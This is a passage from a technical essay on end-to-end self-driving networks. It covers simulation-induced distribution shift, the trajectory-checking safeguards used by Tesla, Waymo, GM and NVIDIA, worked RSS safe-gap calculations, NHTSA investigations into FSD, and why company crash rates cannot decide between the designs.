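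Practice in a simple object-level simulator leaves a gap for the modular stack as well. The simulator's boxes are correct at any distance, whereas the real detector may fail at close range. The planner learns to recover from being too close to a lorry, but the recovery works only if the detector finds the lorry. Engineers can add artificial errors to the boxes, but they first have to find out which errors the detector makes in those situations, which requires rendered images or a test track. Object-level practice therefore reduces the planner's share of self-induced shift but not perception's.

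### What the simulator gets wrong

Rendered images can be faithful near the recorded path. Lin and colleagues compared three end-to-end networks on real nuScenes images and on reconstructions of the same scenes, and the open-loop errors were very similar. UniAD's error was much larger when measured along its own rollouts. This is direct evidence of self-induced shift in planning, since an unfamiliar image style would also have raised the open-loop errors on the reconstructions. But the open-loop comparison used positions where a camera had been, where reconstructions fit best.

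The images deteriorate away from the logged path, so developers end or discard drives that stray too far. Gao and colleagues end an episode after a collision or a large deviation because the images that follow are too noisy to learn from. Lin and colleagues discard counterfactual drives beyond a set distance. *Lao Siji* keeps only situations within 4 m of the logged path in some of its scenes, and stops at the first infraction. A network can learn to correct a drift of a metre this way, but it gets no practice at recovering after it has mounted the pavement. Gao and colleagues also report poor rendering of pedestrians and of scenes in low light.

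The other weakness is that road users in RAD and AlpaSim, as in DriveE2E, don't react to the car. This matters a great deal for merging, where the driver behind would normally make room or refuse to, but hardly at all for late braking, because the driver ahead would have braked anyway. RAD also encourages the car to speed up when something is about to hit it from behind, which may teach it to speed away from collisions that a real driver behind it would prevent by braking. *RoG-DAgger* works in CARLA, but it also assumes for short periods that other road users don't react.

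These rendering errors matter more when training also updates the perception layers. A planner that takes boxes as input never receives the image of a badly rendered pedestrian. In an end-to-end network with every layer trainable, the signal that could correct the features for a close-up lorry could equally teach the network to rely on a halo that the reconstruction leaves around the lorry.

### A new policy reaches new situations

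Successful training changes how the car drives, and so which situations it meets. In the lane-keeping example, a network that has learned to correct at 0.6 m no longer reaches the offsets where the earlier network drifted, but it may now meet a stronger crosswind at the edge of its new range. Da Col and colleagues therefore train only on the 512 most recent rollouts, adding 32 new ones each round. Gao and colleagues regularly send the updated network to the simulators that collect the drives.

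Old rollouts remain partly useful for training. In Garcia-Cobo and colleagues' traffic experiments, collecting rollouts once with the original network raised a realism score from 0.7653 to 0.7664. Continually replacing them raised it to 0.7673, so a single collection achieved a little over half the gain. The differences are small, and old rollouts may be less useful for a camera network than in these simulations, which didn't use cameras.

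DIVA's vehicle program went out of date in the same way. Wang and colleagues had measured the car's response with constant inputs and abrupt steps. The first controller they trained used moderate, smooth throttle instead. The program had little data on such inputs and overestimated the car's speed. They call this policy-induced model shift. They corrected it by adjusting 12 numbers with data from that controller's drives, then trained the final controller. A very different controller could require another correction.

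Failures remain frequent after fine-tuning with OPTED. LTFv6 averaged 0.43 km between collisions or departures from the road in AlpaSim, up from 0.23 km.

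## Which interfaces do production systems keep, and what do they catch?

Closed-loop training reduces failures but does not eliminate them, so a self-driving car needs some safeguard between the network's output and the car's actions. Companies describe their safeguards in blog posts, talks and interviews, which outline the software but give hardly any error rates. Outsiders can rarely verify these accounts.

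### Outputs that Tesla can read but the car need not use

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI, made the company's case for end-to-end training in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He said that a single network turns camera images and other readings into the next action. This network runs Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which car owners have to supervise.

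His main objection to explicit interfaces is that nobody can define them well. In one of his clips, FSD waits for chickens that want to cross the road. In another, it backs up and drives around geese resting there. Engineers building a modular stack would have to think in advance of adding an output for what a bird intends. He adds that explicit interfaces lose information and that passing uncertainty through a whole stack is hard.

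Elluswamy wrote on X that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). If so, Tesla's training uses planning errors to adjust the image layers, which UniAD leaves frozen.

Engineers can still prompt Tesla's network for readable outputs, including occupied space, objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, or ask it in plain language to explain a decision. A small version of the language model already runs in FSD version 14, according to the translated post in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). But Elluswamy, Tesla's AI head, says only the control actions matter in the car and calls everything else auxiliary.

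In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) compares these outputs to reasoning traces. If FSD parks too close to a white car, engineers can inspect its 3D reconstruction to see whether it misjudged the geometry. He also presents such checks as a way to guarantee behaviour in rare situations. That claim is too strong, because the plan need not depend on these outputs.

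Tesla's cars also carry two chips, each running a copy of the networks, and the copies check each other. This protects against a failed chip or power supply, but identical copies that receive the same images will misread them in the same way.

### Readable outputs that can stop the car

Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, uses both learned and explicit interfaces. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which learned features connect the parts and training signals pass back through all of them. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout, which the car uses to check for errors while it drives.

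According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the readable outputs also let engineers test the perception part alone, by comparing the objects it detects with those known to be in the scene. The article is an independent comparison, but much of its evidence comes from company papers and interviews.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours fewer, larger models over many small modules but rejects a single black box. An independent layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says this check is needed because even the best models still hallucinate and a car on the road can't reload and try again.

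General Motors describes a similar layout in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), an article by its director of onboard autonomy. Decoders turn shared features into tracks and maps, which both the planner and the "guardrails" on its path can use. Agarwal argues that guardrails alone are not enough, because a pure end-to-end network inside them remains hard to inspect and validate. The article reports no test results. GM's planner also receives the shared features directly, so it could learn to make little use of the tracks.

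The car-parts maker Bosch also keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning. Its technology chief, Mathias Pillin, says that end-to-end training adapts the interfaces between them. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that an audience member asked Pillin how interpretable those interfaces are and got no clear answer. The question matters because training that can change an interface may not preserve its units.

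Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, has argued against Tesla's approach since 2023. In *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe that approach as a switch away from "a well-engineered system". A forum thread, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*, quotes Mobileye as calling end-to-end learning "neither necessary nor sufficient". Mobileye prefers a compound system with several components.

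The British company Wayve makes public statements that are the closest to Tesla's. It trains one foundation model for the whole driving task, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI found no account of how this works. In 2024 Wayve also described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that could take in other types of sensor data, and the article suggests it may resemble the perception part of Waymo's system.

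NVIDIA runs two complete planners, according to a company speaker at a September 2026 conference covered in Nikkei Business's sponsored report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). A classical stack and a newer reasoning stack each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and chooses one in real time. A PwC consultant at the same event said most developers now combine rules for safety limits with an end-to-end network for judging the situation.

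### A safe distance in numbers

A trajectory checker takes the planned path with its times, the car's own position and speed, and an estimate of nearby road users and the road. It tests the path against rules. One widely known rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of definitions that Mobileye researchers published in 2017. It gives the gap a car needs in order to stop safely if the car ahead brakes hard:

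```
safe gap = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)
```

The car's own speed is v, and the speed of the car ahead is u. The car behind takes r seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance covered while responding, the third is the braking distance, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

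Take a car at 15 metres per second that responds in half a second, with a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

| Speed of the car ahead | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 15.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 22.8 m |
| 5 m/s | 27.5 m |
| 0 m/s | 29.1 m |

With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration during the response, the formula gives 26.25 m, the stopping distance in the braking contract.

The rule assumes a worst case for the car ahead and needs no forecast, so an error in the prediction module cannot affect it. The assumption can fail because a car that hits a barrier stops much faster than its brakes could stop it. Elluswamy shows such a crash on a motorway, where FSD requested about 4 metres per second squared of braking while the car ahead was still sliding towards the barrier. A checker using only the formula would have accepted a plan to keep going while the gap was large enough. The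 formula sets only a minimum gap, so the planner has to provide any further caution.

Rules can also be too strict. In another of Elluswamy's examples, FSD crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which a rule against crossing the centre line would prevent. A better rule would allow the manoeuvre if the lane is clear far enough ahead. If going around the puddle takes four seconds at 10 metres per second, and an oncoming car might approach at 15, the lane has to be clear for at least 100 m, so the checker has to be able to detect cars at that distance.

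If a path fails the check, the checker may lower the path's speed, pick another candidate or switch to a fallback, such as following the last approved path and then braking to a stop. Under RSS, the car must brake at b or harder after the response time until the gap is safe again. Waymo calls its layer a "hard backstop" and describes it as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Engineers can't prove such a layer correct on paper as they could a short formula, so it needs statistical testing.

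### What a rejected path reveals

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 m behind another travelling at 10 m/s, and the network plans to maintain the car's speed. The checker rejects the plan because the safe gap is 22.8 m. This prevents the unsafe action, but engineers can't tell from the log whether the network misjudged the distance or the other car's speed, or judged both correctly and planned badly. A contract between perception and planning would distinguish these cases. In Motional's cyclist test, a rule-based backup stopped the car every time, although the planner kept choosing paths towards the cyclist.

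The checker can also be wrong. If its perception reports the car ahead at 15 metres per second instead of 10, the required gap falls to 15.0 m and the checker accepts the dangerous plan. To rely on the rule, engineers need bounds on the errors in the checker's inputs. With errors of up to 1 m in the gap and 1 metre per second in the speed, the checker should require a reported gap of 25.0 m when the reported speed is 10 metres per second. This is another perception contract, but it protects only the checker's decision and doesn't cover the inputs the planner uses.

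How much a checker catches depends on whether it fails independently of the planner. Suppose the planner and the checker each miss a vehicle once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million encounters. If the planner and checker share features, and the checker misses nine of every ten vehicles that the planner misses, both miss it 900 times in a million.

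Waymo's separate checking layer may rely on inputs from the same model that plans the car's path. According to Waymo's 2025 post, the same decoder generates both the path and the signals for validating it, and the post describes no second perception system. Lidar and radar still help, because they may detect a vehicle that glare hides from the cameras. NVIDIA's classical and reasoning stacks are probably less likely to make the same mistakes than two copies of one network would be, although they may share sensors.

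Using two planners also makes it harder to choose a path, because an arbiter has to decide which planner is right. If one planner brakes for a pedestrian and the other drives on, choosing the braking path is usually safe but causes needless stops when the detection is false. If one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them halfway can steer the car toward the obstacle. The arbiter therefore has to consider its previous choice as well as the two current paths.

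### A new neighbour for the planner

A checker adds another interface, and the data crossing it can shift too. Suppose a planner learned from drivers who keep a 12 m gap at 15 m/s in dense traffic, but the checker requires 15 m. The checker brakes until the gap reaches 15 m, the planner speeds up to restore the 12 m it learned, and the checker brakes again. Each part passes its own tests, because the planner matches the recorded drivers and the checker enforces its rule correctly, but together they make the car repeatedly speed up and brake.

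An override can also trigger the inertia problem. After the checker brakes, a planner that copies the car's current speed will tend to stay slow even on a clear road, and it may have no input indicating that the checker slowed the car.

The checker changes which states the car reaches, so engineers need closed-loop tests with it switched on. They also need tests with it off, to find out how often the planner alone would cause a collision. On Bench2Drive, testing only with the default controller hid how badly UniAD steered.

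Developers can also include the checker in closed-loop training, but they have to penalize rejected plans. If the checker always brakes in time and training penalizes only collisions, the planner is never penalized for failing to brake.

Needless overrides are also risky. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one path in 100,000, the car brakes without cause about once every 2.8 hours of driving, possibly with another car close behind. Engineers could loosen the rule to prevent this, but that would again change the situations the planner has to handle. Retraining the planner also changes which paths the checker receives, so each new pairing of planner and checker needs its own tests.

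### What regulators have asked about

In most Teslas that run FSD, a human acts as the checker. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 2024 whether FSD copes with reduced visibility. It has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, listing nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the agency was examining six more incidents.

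NHTSA's July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns FSD's potential failure to detect that poor visibility is degrading its performance and to alert the driver in time. Such a warning checks perception's assumptions, so the agency's question is close to one about an interface.

The warning has to come early. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, a car at 25 metres per second travels 62.5 m in that time and another 52 m while braking at 6 metres per second squared. In fog with 60 m of visibility, a warning that comes when the obstacle appears is too late, so FSD has to react to the fog before it can see an obstacle. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, Tesla's update for this purpose might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

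An engineering analysis is not a finding of a defect. A camera-only modular stack would need the same warning, so the crashes do not show that end-to-end training was at fault. Radar, which Waymo says can measure through fog and heavy rain, would help either design.

A second investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles and violations including running red lights. The agency's information request to Tesla adds driving on the wrong side of the road and violations at railway crossings. A checker could forbid all of these if it knew the colour of the light or the direction of the lane. The list doesn't explain why the violations happened. A car that ran a red light may have misread it, or read it correctly and gone anyway, and Tesla could use the network's traffic-light output to try to check which happened.

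Even a simple rule, such as a school-zone speed limit, can be hard to check, because the checker has to determine from the scene whether the zone is active. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

Tesla's Cybercab has no permanent steering wheel or brake pedal, so it has no human backup. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards, which is separate from how the car's network plans.

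One approval rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, requires evidence about an intermediate output. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the car detects other road users, and a testing body verifies that distance. For cars limited to 60 km/h, it must be at least 46 m. An end-to-end network with a good detection head could satisfy this requirement, but the test would not show that its planner uses the detections.

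### Why crash rates cannot decide between the designs

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Elluswamy says that Teslas on FSD are twice as safe as Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. The two figures use different baselines, and both come from the companies themselves. In a June letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's FSD statistics misleading and incomplete.

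Even better statistics would not separate the effect of the network from the other differences between Waymo and FSD. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how it starts in a limited area and expands in stages. FSD relies on cameras and works across whole countries, usually with a driver ready to intervene.

Driver supervision alone can make a network that errs more often crash less often. Suppose one network makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and its driver corrects 99 in 100, which leaves one crash per million kilometres. A second network makes a tenth as many errors but has no driver to correct them, so it crashes once every 100,000 km, ten times as often.

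Even if researchers could adjust for all this, the comparison would not isolate the effect of joint training, because both companies say they train end to end. According to Understanding AI, Drago Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that "end to end" describes how a network is trained, and that a network trained this way can still have modules.

Public records add little detail about the software involved. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) says that redactions in federal records raise questions about how much the public can learn from them. Its headline also groups FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's more limited driver-assistance system.

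Comparing one company's cars before and after a design change would remove some of these differences. But Yoshida quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who says a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle". He is suspicious of any claim that its earlier safety data carries over. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale when a company retrains the planner and keeps the old checker, because the car's existing record comes from the old planner and checker together.
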